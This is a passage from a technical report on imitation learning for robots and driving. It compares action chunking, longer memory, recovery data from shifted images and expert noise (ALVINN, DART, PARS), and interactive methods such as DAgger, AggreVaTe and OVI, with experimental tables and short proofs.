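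A fixed delay was not enough on four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic. The table gives success rates, with the best chunk length and delay for each row.

| Tasks | One action from the current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
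| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining gap by comparing a chunking policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. During training, the policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. A fixed delay uses only one of these relationships, while executing chunks uses many in turn. Choosing a new delay at random at every step also uses many, and it closed most of the gap. Random delays also matched or beat executing chunks in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 runs per method.

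If this explanation is right, a true ensemble of separately trained policies should do even better. Such an ensemble raised success from 12.6% to 41.5% in Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% in Tool Hang, although training several networks takes more compute.

Lazzati and colleagues give hidden memory a smaller role than Zeng and colleagues do. Across the Libero-90 tasks, they found little correlation between how much the person's actions seemed to depend on the past and how much chunks helped. In some tasks, chunks helped considerably even though the current observation predicted the person's actions about as well as an older one. However, these clones had only 50 demonstrations per task, so they may resemble the table-task clones that had too little data, for which compounding error also mattered.

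The results also depend on how often the robot acts. Most of these experiments used 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delays no longer matched the performance of chunks, but performance improved greatly when the policy treated each group of five actions as one. People probably update their movements only two to ten times a second, so several consecutive recorded actions can come from a single decision.

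### Longer memory and faster reactions

If chunks make up for missing memory, they should help less when a policy has a longer memory. Zeng and colleagues tested this in the table task by giving clones of the human operator 2 to 20 frames of memory. The best policy executed six actions at a time with 2 frames, but only one or two with 16 or 20 frames.

Longer histories required more data. With 200 demonstrations from the program with hidden memory, long-memory policies still did worse if they executed fewer than four actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that used 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the 13-run difference could be due to chance. The result still shows that a policy can react quickly without losing the success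 that long chunks provide.

Two tasks with a real two-armed robot gave similar results. In one, the robot had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle. In the other, it had to slide a paper slip into a plastic bag barely larger than the slip.

| Frames received | Actions executed per look | Success with the pill | Success with the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
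| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

Each setting had only 20 runs, and the best long-memory policy beat the best short-memory one by just three runs with the pill and one with the bag. The evidence that memory makes short chunks usable is stronger. With two executed actions, increasing memory from 2 to 8 frames added eight successful runs with the pill and five with the bag.

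In their policies for the table, gear and real-robot tasks, Zeng and colleagues used one image-processing network for the whole history and another for the latest two frames. During training, they hid the second network's output 30% of the time so that the policy could not ignore the older frames. They also had to choose carefully when to stop training, because in the pill task the final version of a policy succeeded up to 40% less often than an earlier one.

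Lazzati and colleagues doubt that memory can do everything chunks do. A longer history helps a policy copy a pause, but it may not reduce compounding error or provide the benefits of an ensemble. Causal confusion may also persist. In one of the two simulators that Zeng and colleagues used for the block task, success fell substantially as they added frames. They suspect that the simulator's plain images made different situations look alike, which left the policy more dependent on misleading cues in its history.

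## Adding recovery data without asking the expert again

Action chunks and longer memory change how a policy uses its demonstrations, but they don't add examples of how to recover from states the demonstrations don't cover. Developers can add these examples by computing corrective actions for artificial off-course states, or by disturbing the expert during recording and keeping the expert's corrections. Neither method requires anyone to review the learner's own mistakes.

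### Shifted road images

The idea goes back to ALVINN, the network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the network on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads seen from many positions and angles. The label for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead, so every off-center view came with a corrective action.

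*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that images of artificial roads took about six hours to generate, and that a network trained on gentle artificial curves performed poorly on a sharp real one. Pomerleau therefore switched to camera images recorded while a person drove. These contained few off-center views, so software made 14 shifted copies of each image, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimeters, to show how the road would have looked from those positions. In a later version, Pomerleau also rotated the images by up to six degrees.

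Each new image needed a new steering label, which Pomerleau, in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, derives from geometry. The driver's own path leads to a target point at a distance l ahead. If d is how far to the side the shifted vehicle would miss that point by driving straight, then an arc of radius

r = (l² + d²)/(2d)

leads to it. Pomerleau found that steering was accurate and stable when l was the distance covered in two to three seconds. On a straight road, a sideways shift s and a rotation θ give d = cos θ × (s + l tan θ). The lane-keeping car from the start of this report, 70 centimeters right of center and pointing one degree to the right, has d = 1.57 meters if l is 50 meters. The label for that view is a left turn with a radius of about 800 meters.

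Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 meters of bicycle path. One that learned only from unaltered camera images soon drove off the right side. A second, which also learned from shifted and rotated images, completed the stretch but averaged 29 centimeters right of center. The third used these altered images too, but kept a varied stock of 200 earlier images during training, and it averaged 3 centimeters right of center. The training drive ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on learning that turn too well. So the test shows that more varied data helped, but not how much of the gain came from learning to recover.

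Artificial images can also introduce misleading cues. Shifting an image leaves a blank area at one edge, and Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the road markings sideways. The length of the smear depended on the correct steering angle, so the network learned to steer by the smear and drove poorly on real images, which had none. Filling the area by extending the markings along the direction of the road reduced steering error on 100 real test images by 37%.

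Later driving systems developed the same idea. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA used cameras on the left and right of a car to record real off-center views, and labeled them with steering that would bring the car back to center. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving model from Waymo, worked with recorded paths instead of camera images. Its developers moved the car off its recorded path and fitted a smooth path back to it.

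### Noisy copies and computed corrections

A simpler technique is to add random noise to a recorded state and keep the old action as its label. If the expert drove straight ahead in the center of the lane, the noisy copy pairs a view from 70 centimeters to the right with the same command to drive straight ahead. The policy learns to give the same command when its view changes slightly, but it does not learn to steer back toward the center.

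In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) use noisy copies to start training walking robots. They note that the copies broaden the range of observations but don't provide recovery actions. The robots learn to recover in a later stage, which starts simulated runs from disturbed states and improves the policy's actions. A noisy copy can pair altered joint readings with the original depth image, so the policy could recognize the image and ignore the readings. Liu and colleagues blanked some of the images to make this harder.

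Shifted road images provide the missing recovery actions because the developer computes a new label for each artificial state. This requires a model of how actions change the state. ALVINN needed only the camera's position, the assumption of a flat road and a simple steering rule, but a robot hand that touches and moves objects is much harder to model. CCIL, a method by Ke and colleagues, learns a local model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and uses it to compute corrective actions. Errors in such a model lead to errors in the training labels.

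### Noise while the expert acts

The expert can supply real corrections if something pushes the machine off course during the demonstration. Pomerleau considered asking drivers to swerve on purpose, but rejected the idea as time-consuming and dangerous in traffic. Someone would also have had to switch off learning during each swerve, or the network would have learned to leave the road as well as return to it.

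Adding noise to the expert's commands solves the labeling problem. The machine executes the noisy command, but the computer records the one the expert intended. The learner can then copy the expert's response to each deviation without also copying the noise that caused it.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, introduced an algorithm that matches this noise to the clone's own errors:

1. Record several demonstrations while adding random noise to the expert's commands.
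2. Train a clone on the intended actions from all demonstrations so far.
3. Compare the clone's actions with the expert's in recorded states, and give the noise the same pattern of errors.
4. Scale the noise to the total error expected from the finished clone.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new noise, then train the final policy on all the data.

For continuous actions, the pattern in step 3 is the matrix

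Σ = average of (clone's action − expert's action)(clone's action − expert's action)ᵀ,

which records how large the errors are in each part of the action and how they vary together. If the clone steers badly but controls its speed well, most of the noise goes into the steering. For discrete actions, the noise replaces the expert's choice as often as the clone disagrees with it.

The noise is meant to bring the demonstrations closer to the clone's own rollouts. If the error at each step lies between 0 and 1, the clone's total error in its own rollouts differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

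T√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of runs. Without noise, D is infinite if the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the clone ever departs from it. Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise makes D finite. This is a weak guarantee, because the bound is informative only if D is below 2. The proof also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves.

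Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained network as the expert. It performed as well on all four as DAgger, which asks the expert about states the learner reaches. Ordinary cloning did worse on two. On the humanoid task, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. Its noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert.

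They then asked four people to teach a real robot to push food packages aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and 30 more with each method. The success rate was 49% with ordinary cloning and 79% with DART when the noise had three times the variance of the clone's measured errors. At six times the variance, DART's success rate fell to 72%. Laskey and colleagues suggest this may have been too much noise for people to handle.

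### Why fixed random noise can be enough

DART needs several rounds of recording and training because it adjusts the noise to the clone. Zhang and colleagues, who also proved the theorem on action chunks, show that under certain conditions one round with fixed noise is enough. They record half the demonstrations normally. In the other half, they add noise of size up to σ, equally likely in every direction, to the expert's commands. Ordinary cloning on all the intended actions then gives

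rollout error ≤ K × (T/σ²) × error on the mixed demonstrations.

Both errors are measured as in the theorem on action chunks, and K again does not depend on T, so the error cannot grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, where action chunks alone are not enough.

The earlier pair of systems had identical recordings, but noise makes x nonzero, which makes the two experts act differently. If noise adds 0.1 to the command u, x becomes 0.1 at the next step. The expert in system 1 then subtracts 0.14 from its usual action, while the expert in system 2 adds 0.09.

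This works in general because a clone's mistakes and the added noise both affect the machine through its actions, so small mistakes mainly push the state in directions that the noise also covers. Errors can build up fastest in the directions where actions move the state most easily, and the training data is also most varied there. The noise hardly varies the state in directions that actions barely affect, but errors build up slowly in those directions too. Zhang and colleagues prove that the remaining effects, which come from the system's nonlinearity, are small enough to ignore if the clone stays close to the expert's path.

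The factor 1/σ² reflects how precisely the data determine the expert's response to deviations. Suppose the clone's response to a deviation x is wrong by kx. If noise moves the state by σ, the squared error in the recording is k²σ², so k² is at most about the training error divided by σ². Larger noise makes a wrong response easier to detect, up to a limit set by how sharply the policies and the dynamics curve.

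The noiseless half of the demonstrations is also necessary. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the next state is x + u and the expert chooses u = −x, which brings the state to zero in one step and keeps it there. In many dimensions, the length of the noise is almost always close to σ, so the noisy recordings contain states about σ from zero but almost none very close to it. A clone could match every noisy recording and still choose the wrong action at zero, a mistake that a single noiseless demonstration would reveal because the expert spends nearly all its time there.

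The theorem has demanding assumptions. The system must be incrementally stable under the expert's control, so the expert must be able to recover from the disturbances. The dynamics, the expert and the clone must be smooth, which is doubtful when a robot makes or breaks contact with an object. The proof also takes the error on the mixed demonstrations as given, so it does not show how many demonstrations are needed to make that error small.

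### Fixed noise against DAgger and DART

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed noise, DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, using trained networks as experts and 300-step runs. They gave each method the same number of demonstrations, split into five rounds for DAgger and DART. On HalfCheetah, fixed noise performed about as well as the other two when it was strong enough. On the humanoid, fixed noise reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor early rollouts with DAgger and noise that was too strong with DART. However, they tried several strengths of fixed noise, and a developer can find the best one only by testing the resulting policies.

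Two variations tested on HalfCheetah support the design. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one did very badly at the highest noise level. The share of noisy demonstrations made little difference once there were enough of them, which is consistent with a more detailed version of the theorem.

These results seem to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that fixed noise of equal strength in every direction performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. The strength of the noise may explain much of the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a variance of 1 in each part of the action without tuning it. For the humanoid's 17-part action, this gives noise with a typical overall size of about 4.1, whereas the strongest noise Zhang and colleagues used had a size of 0.25. If both studies scaled the actions in the same way, Laskey and colleagues' noise was about 16 times stronger.

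Noise can also help a policy that uses action chunks. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit on Tool Hang, with 50 demonstrations and weak noise in half of them, but they caution that noise works less well with long chunks. The expert's tenth action in a chunk depends on disturbances that the policy cannot predict when the chunk begins, so the corrections look like random variation in the policy's training targets.

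### Recovery from existing recordings

Adding noise during demonstrations requires new recordings. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) proposes a method called PARS that uses only existing ones. It is designed for policies that predict a sequence of actions (20 steps in the paper's experiments). During training, PARS randomly alters the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper but leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. The last ten predicted actions must then match the recording, while the first ten can differ from it. The policy also trains on the unaltered data in the ordinary way.

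Suppose a joint moves from 0.50 to 0.70 radians in a recording, and PARS changes the starting reading to 0.55. The predicted movements must still end at 0.70, so they have to add up to 0.15 instead of 0.20. The policy can spread the correction over the free steps. Nobody needs to compute the path back, because the demonstration already shows where the robot should end up.

Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task. They also trained versions on noisy copies that kept the whole original sequence as the target. The table gives average success rates.

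| Policy | Ordinary training | Noisy copies | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Diffusion with filtering of unlikely sequences | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

The PARS figures use the best setting for each task, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are. With 50 runs, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If two settings were equally good on such a task, choosing the better one using the same test runs would raise the reported rate by about four points on average.

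Park and Lee tested recovery more directly in a separate experiment. They started from off-course states that the ordinary policies had reached and measured how far each predicted movement was from the nearest joint positions in the demonstrations. With ordinary training, this distance generally grew over the 20 steps. With PARS, it ended smaller than it began for four of the six policies and grew much less for the other two, which were diffusion policies. Some of the diffusion policies' free movements also exceeded the acceleration limit used to plan the demonstrations.

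Policies that predicted one action at a time almost always failed. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 0.5% of runs and CCIL in 1.2%. Stable-BC, the best of five methods designed to make such policies more robust, reached 9.8%. These rates are surprisingly low, given that single-action policies succeeded in 68.9% of runs on the Libero-90 tasks that Lazzati and colleagues used. The tasks differ, but something about this setup may have been especially hard for single-action policies. Because ordinary cloning almost never succeeded, the comparison is also a poor test of whether computed corrections help.

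All the tests took place in simulation, and the policies received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of camera images. PARS also leaves out many real mistakes because it alters only the robot's own readings. If a gripper is holding a cup, moving the gripper moves the cup too, but PARS would leave the cup where it was. It also cannot create a state in which the robot has knocked the cup over.

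### Errors that noise does not reproduce

Random noise does not reproduce the effect of a clone's steady bias, because random errors partly cancel out. In the earlier car model with λ = 0.9, independent random errors of about one millimeter per step produce a typical deviation of 2.3 millimeters, while a steady error of the same size produces 10 millimeters. A clone with a steady bias can therefore leave the region covered by the noisy demonstrations even if the noise is as large as its errors. DART's matrix includes the size of a steady bias, but its noise still pushes equally often in both directions. Tripling the variance, as in the cupboard experiment, makes the region only 1.7 times as wide.

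Noise in the expert's commands may never produce failures that begin without a small physical deviation, such as a car failing to notice a red light or a robot losing track of how often it has aligned a table leg. Even with the noise, the expert notices the light and remembers the alignment, so the demonstrations continue normally.

Stronger noise covers more states, but it makes recording more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues limited the noise for the humanoid because its expert began to fall, which ended demonstrations early. A fall in simulation only loses some data, but a real robot could be damaged or injure someone. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. A surgeon's hand or a car beside a cliff can tolerate little random disturbance. If the expert cannot recover from a disturbance, the recording contains a failure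 instead of a correction.

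## DAgger: asking the expert about states the learner reaches

Noise in the expert's commands only approximates the learner's mistakes, and it doesn't reproduce failures such as not noticing a red light. A more direct approach is to run the learner, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each one. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 as an alternative to two methods that had good guarantees but were hard to use.

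### Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed both earlier methods in 2010, in the same paper as the T² theorem. Forward training uses a separate policy for each step of the task. The policy for step 1 learns the expert's actions in the starting states. The learner runs this policy for one step, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the labels train the policy for step 2. In general, the policy for step t trains on the states that the first t − 1 policies produce. These are the same kinds of states it will meet in use, so there is no covariate shift.

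However, forward training needs a round of training for every step. A thirty-second drive with ten steering commands a second takes 300 rounds and produces 300 policies. The developer cannot stop early, because the final step has no policy until the last round. The method does not work for tasks with no fixed end.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) instead builds a random mixture of policies, any of which can act at any step. At first, the expert chooses every action. In each round, the algorithm runs the current mixture, trains a new policy on the expert's actions in the states the mixture visited, and transfers a fraction α of the expert's remaining probability to the new policy. After n rounds, the expert's probability is (1 − α)^n, and the policy from round i has probability α(1 − α)^(i−1). At the end, the algorithm removes the expert and rescales the other probabilities to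 sum to 1.

The mixture keeps all its policies, including the worst ones. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the policy from the first round still chooses 11% of the actions, although it is an ordinary clone trained only on the expert's states, while the newest policy chooses 1.5%. A smaller α would make the transfer more gradual, but the proof that SMILe's error grows almost linearly with T sets α at order 1/T² and requires on the order of T² log T rounds. For T = 300, that is about half a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

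### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger keeps one policy and one growing set of data:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy. At each step, let the expert choose the action with probability β, and the policy otherwise.
3. For every state in the run, record the action the expert would take there, even if the policy did something else.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
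5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the lane-keeping example, the first policy drifts 70 centimeters to the right. For each view along the way, the expert supplies the steering angle that leads back to the center. The next policy trains on these corrections and the original demonstrations. If the new policy drifts differently, the next round will record that too.

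The mixing weight β is optional, and in the simplest version the expert acts only during the original demonstrations. Letting the expert take some of the actions in early rounds can make the data more useful, because early policies make many mistakes and may spend most of a run in states that later policies will never visit. But β has to shrink quickly. Even at β = 0.01, the expert acts at least once in almost every 1,000-step run, so the states are not entirely the learner's own. A common schedule is β = p^(i−1) in round i. With p = 0.5, β falls below 1/1,000 in round 11.

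The theory guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good. The last one may not be the best, so step 5 includes validation. The same guarantee holds on average if the developer picks one of the policies at random for each run. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, add that the last policy is also a safe choice if the states the learner visits have stopped changing from round to round.

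### Why errors in the learner's own states matter

The guarantee for DAgger builds on the uTε bound, where u is recoverability and ε is the learner's error rate in its own states. The proof hands the expert's decisions to the learner one at a time, starting with the first. The learner's extra cost is then the sum, over all T steps, of the average of

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π*(s))

over the states the learner reaches at that step. This difference is zero where the two actions agree and at most u where they do not, so the total is at most uTε.

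The same argument in the opposite order gives the bound for cloning. The learner now takes over the last decision first, then the last two, and so on. Each change compares two actions in a state the expert reaches, with the learner in control afterward. The error rate in these states can be measured on held-out demonstrations, but the learner may never recover from a wrong action, so each one can increase the total loss by as much as T. The sum is at most T²ε. DAgger avoids the extra factor of T by measuring errors in the states the learner reaches, so its bound depends on the expert's ability to recover rather than the learner's.

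### No-regret learning

The uTε bound is useful only if training can find a policy that makes few errors in the states it visits. This is difficult because each new policy visits different states. Ross and colleagues solved the problem by treating DAgger as online learning, in which the learner must choose before it knows how its choice will be scored.

In round i of online learning, the learner picks a policy π_i, and then receives a loss function ℓ_i that assigns a loss to every possible policy. The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds. The learner's average regret after N rounds is

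γ_N = (1/N)[ℓ_1(π_1) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] − min over π of (1/N)[ℓ_1(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)],

which compares its own losses with those of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if γ_N goes to zero as N grows.

The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* give linear regression as an example. The learner chooses the weights of a linear formula, and an opponent who has seen them chooses the next data point. The learner can still keep its average regret at order 1/√N by using follow-the-regularized-leader, which fits all the earlier points in each round with a small penalty on large weights.

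In DAgger, ℓ_i(π) is the error that policy π would make in the states visited in round i. Training on the pooled data picks the policy with the lowest total error over all rounds so far, so it is a version of the same strategy. If the expert acts only in the original demonstrations, ℓ_i(π_i) in the later rounds is the error of policy π_i in its own states. Let ε_N be the average error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. Then

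lowest own-state error ≤ average own-state error ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

The first inequality holds because the lowest of N numbers cannot exceed their average, and the second follows from the definition of regret. For example, if ε_N = 0.001 and γ_N = 0.0005, at least one policy errs in at most 0.15% of the states it visits. With u = 1 and T = 1,000, that policy's total cost is at most 1.5 higher than the expert's.

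Pooling works because it makes the policy change slowly. By round 20, the newest data are only a twentieth of the total, so the next policy will usually behave much like the last one and meet similar states. This requires a strongly convex training loss, roughly one that is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Without it, training could alternate between two policies forever. Suppose policy A errs in 60% of the states A visits and in none of the states B visits, and the reverse is true of B. After each round with A, the data favor B, and after each round with B, they favor A. Each policy has an error of 30% on the pooled data but errs 60% of the time when it is in control.

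### What the guarantee requires

According to Ross and colleagues' theorem, after a number of rounds of order uT, apart from logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

This version assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds, although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this. In practice, 20 rounds were enough for good results on 1,000-step tasks, so the theorem seems to require far more rounds than necessary. The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not strongly convex.

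The term ε_N can also be large. It is small only if a single policy can match the expert across all the states the policies visited, including those the early policies reached through their mistakes. A small network may be able to copy a driver in the center of the lane but not in every position on the road. More rounds reduce the regret but don't increase the network's capacity.

The expert must also be available to label any state at any time during training. This is demanding for a person, so human-gated variants relax the requirement by letting the person decide when to intervene. The expert can also be a program. *Interactive Imitation Learning* describes a 2018 project on high-speed off-road driving in which the expert was a planner with expensive sensors and enough computing power to replan continually. The learner had only cheap sensors, including a camera, and learned to reproduce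 the planner's steering and throttle.

Finally, u must be small, or the guarantee is no better than cloning's. The 2014 paper by Ross and Bagnell gives an example in which DAgger may even select a disastrous policy. A car learns to drive near the edge of a cliff, and DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always goes straight, which is easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff at once can therefore have a lower error rate than one that stays on the road and sometimes steers differently from the expert.

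Their remedy, AggreVaTe, accounts for the consequences of each action. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action, then the expert finishes the run. The recorded example contains the state, the action and the total cost from that moment on. The next policy learns to choose actions with a low future cost, so driving off the cliff now counts as a very large error. The bound on the learner's extra cost no longer contains u, because the error already includes the cost of each wrong action. But unless someone can estimate the future cost directly, a whole run yields only one example, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step.

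AggreVaTe can fail if the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Suppose a short, narrow road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so its future cost from there is low, and the learner learns to take that road too. If no policy available to the learner can stay on it, the learner will eventually fall, even though it could have driven the longer road safely.

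### Experiments with two games and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the center. The kart moved at a constant speed, and a linear formula set the steering five times a second from the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

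Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical. After 20 rounds, SMILe's mixture still fell about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15 rounds (about 50 minutes of driving). It also steered more smoothly than SMILe's. Ross and colleagues attribute SMILe's falls partly to the randomness of the mixture, which sometimes picks a bad action.

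The second test used Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs through a stage, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any action. The learner used four linear classifiers, one for each button, and received a simplified version of the last four images along with its own last six actions. The score was the average distance traveled in stages about 4,250 units long.

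Clones often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations did not show how to get past one from right beside it. Adding more demonstrations did not help. The interactive methods reached these states during training and eventually learned to get out of them. DAgger did better than SMILe and SEARN, an older method for sequence prediction that also mixes policies.

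DAgger did best with p = 0.5, reaching an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the expert never acted after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, too many of the early examples show Mario stuck in the same place. This is plausible, but the difference is less than 2%, and p = 0.5 was the best of nine values tested. Too much help clearly slowed learning. With p = 0.9, the expert still chose 14% of the actions in round 20, and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended.

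In the third test, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. One trained with the correct previous letter as input got 83.6%, and DAgger raised this to 85.5% by using the program's own guesses as input during training. The gain is smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the letter unchanged.

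### What interaction adds to log-loss cloning

DAgger's advantage in the games is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that interaction cannot improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions, because that finding applies only when the learner can represent the expert's policy. A linear formula probably cannot copy a person's driving exactly, and the Mario learner did not have the internal game state that the planner used.

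Interaction can also help a learner that can copy the expert, for instance when developers pay for each label instead of each run. Li and Zhang proved this for STAGGER, a version of DAgger that requests one label per round. They also combined STAGGER with ordinary demonstrations so that the learner doesn't start from nothing. In simulated control tasks, both methods consistently outperformed cloning as long as a requested label did not cost much more than a recorded one.

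The expert's own errors are another reason to interact with it. Besides the arithmetic task with a noisy teacher, Sriraman and colleagues tested language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The interactive method designed for noisy teachers did far better than cloning when the teacher was set to choose its words much more randomly, and about as well as cloning when the teacher was less random.

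### Learning the expert's values instead of its actions

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) identify a different benefit. With interaction, the learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, Q(s, a), and not the expert's policy. Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, instead of cost, if the expert takes over after action a in state s.

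The value function can be much simpler than the policy, because experts make many choices that do not matter. In one of the paper's examples, the learner sees a string of n bits and has three actions, two equally good and one bad. The expert picks one of the good actions by a fixed but arbitrary rule that assigns half of all strings to each. With n = 10 there are 1,024 strings, and a set of policies that includes every such rule must contain at least 2^1,013 policies. The value function is the same for every such rule, and it belongs to a family of functions with only two parameters.

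A clone that mixed up the two good actions would lose no reward here, so the huge number of policies shows how hard it is to copy the expert exactly, not how much reward a clone would lose. But a small network that tries to learn an arbitrary rule may have too little capacity left for the choices that do affect reward.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, never observes rewards or the expert's values. It only asks for actions, as DAgger does. Like forward training, it learns one step of the task at a time:

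1. Run the policies learned so far up to step t, many times, and ask the expert for its action in each state reached.
2. Start with a policy for step t that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Among all the candidate value functions, find the one that most favors the expert's actions over the current policy's.
4. Raise the probability of actions to which that function gives a high value, and lower the others.
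5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and use the average of the resulting policies for step t.

This works because the learner's loss is the sum, over all steps, of how much more valuable the expert's action is than the learner's in the states the learner reaches. The same sum appeared in the proof for DAgger, which replaces each term with u times the chance of a disagreement. OVI uses the values themselves, so a harmless disagreement adds nothing to the sum. The true value function is unknown, but it is one of the candidates, so if the expert has almost no advantage under the least favorable candidate, it has almost none under the true one.

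The number of queries in the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and does not depend on the size of the policy class. But it also grows as T⁵, and halving the allowed loss takes 16 times as many queries. A more elaborate version reduces the growth in queries to T³ and the factor of 16 to 4, but it does not similarly reduce the number of practice runs.

### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

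Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner cannot get this benefit from recordings. A three-state example shows the difficulty. From the start, a robot can go to the left room or the right room. In the left room, either of two buttons earns the reward. In the right room, only one does, and the expert knows which. The expert always goes left, but both rooms are equally valuable to it because it would earn the reward in either.

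An ordinary clone copies the expert, goes left and succeeds. A learner that chooses only by value has no reason to prefer either room, so it goes right half the time. The demonstrations never show the room on the right, so the learner presses the wrong button in half of those runs and loses a quarter of the reward on average. More demonstrations do not help, because the expert always goes left. The learner causes its own covariate shift by ignoring choices that make no difference to the expert. Asking the expert once which button to press in the room on the right would solve the problem.

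Viano and colleagues prove a loss of at least a quarter for a broad class of methods that derive their policies from value functions, even with unlimited demonstrations. They also show that the number of demonstrations needed by offline methods in general can grow in proportion to the number of states, even with only two candidate value functions and a two-step task. The table shows when the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and at most polynomially with the task length and the required accuracy.

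| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | Yes, by cloning | Yes, with DAgger |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| Only the reward for each action | No | No |

The last row covers a learner that has information about which states are rewarding but not about which actions lead to them. The negative results describe worst cases. Value-based learning can work offline too if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet.

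### Tests with small networks

If representing values is easier than representing a policy, OVI should have the largest advantage when the learner's network is small. Viano and colleagues tested this in four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a pendulum. The expert was a trained network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units each. For the pole-balancing task, the smallest learner has 22 adjustable weights and the largest has 4,610.

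They compared OVI with cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, a value-based method that uses only demonstrations. They gave the offline methods 10 demonstrations and the interactive ones 10 rounds of labels, and repeated each test 50 times. With full-size networks, cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did best overall and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL usually declined faster than OVI.

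The reason for OVI's advantage seems to depend on the task. On the pole and two-part arm tasks, both value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On the spacecraft and pendulum tasks, the two interactive methods did best, so asking the expert mattered more than learning values. The experiments support the general idea but don't test the theorem's guarantee, because the tested version of OVI differs from the one in the theorem. It uses a single policy for all steps and approximate updates, and it trains on a mixture of expert and learner states because this worked better.

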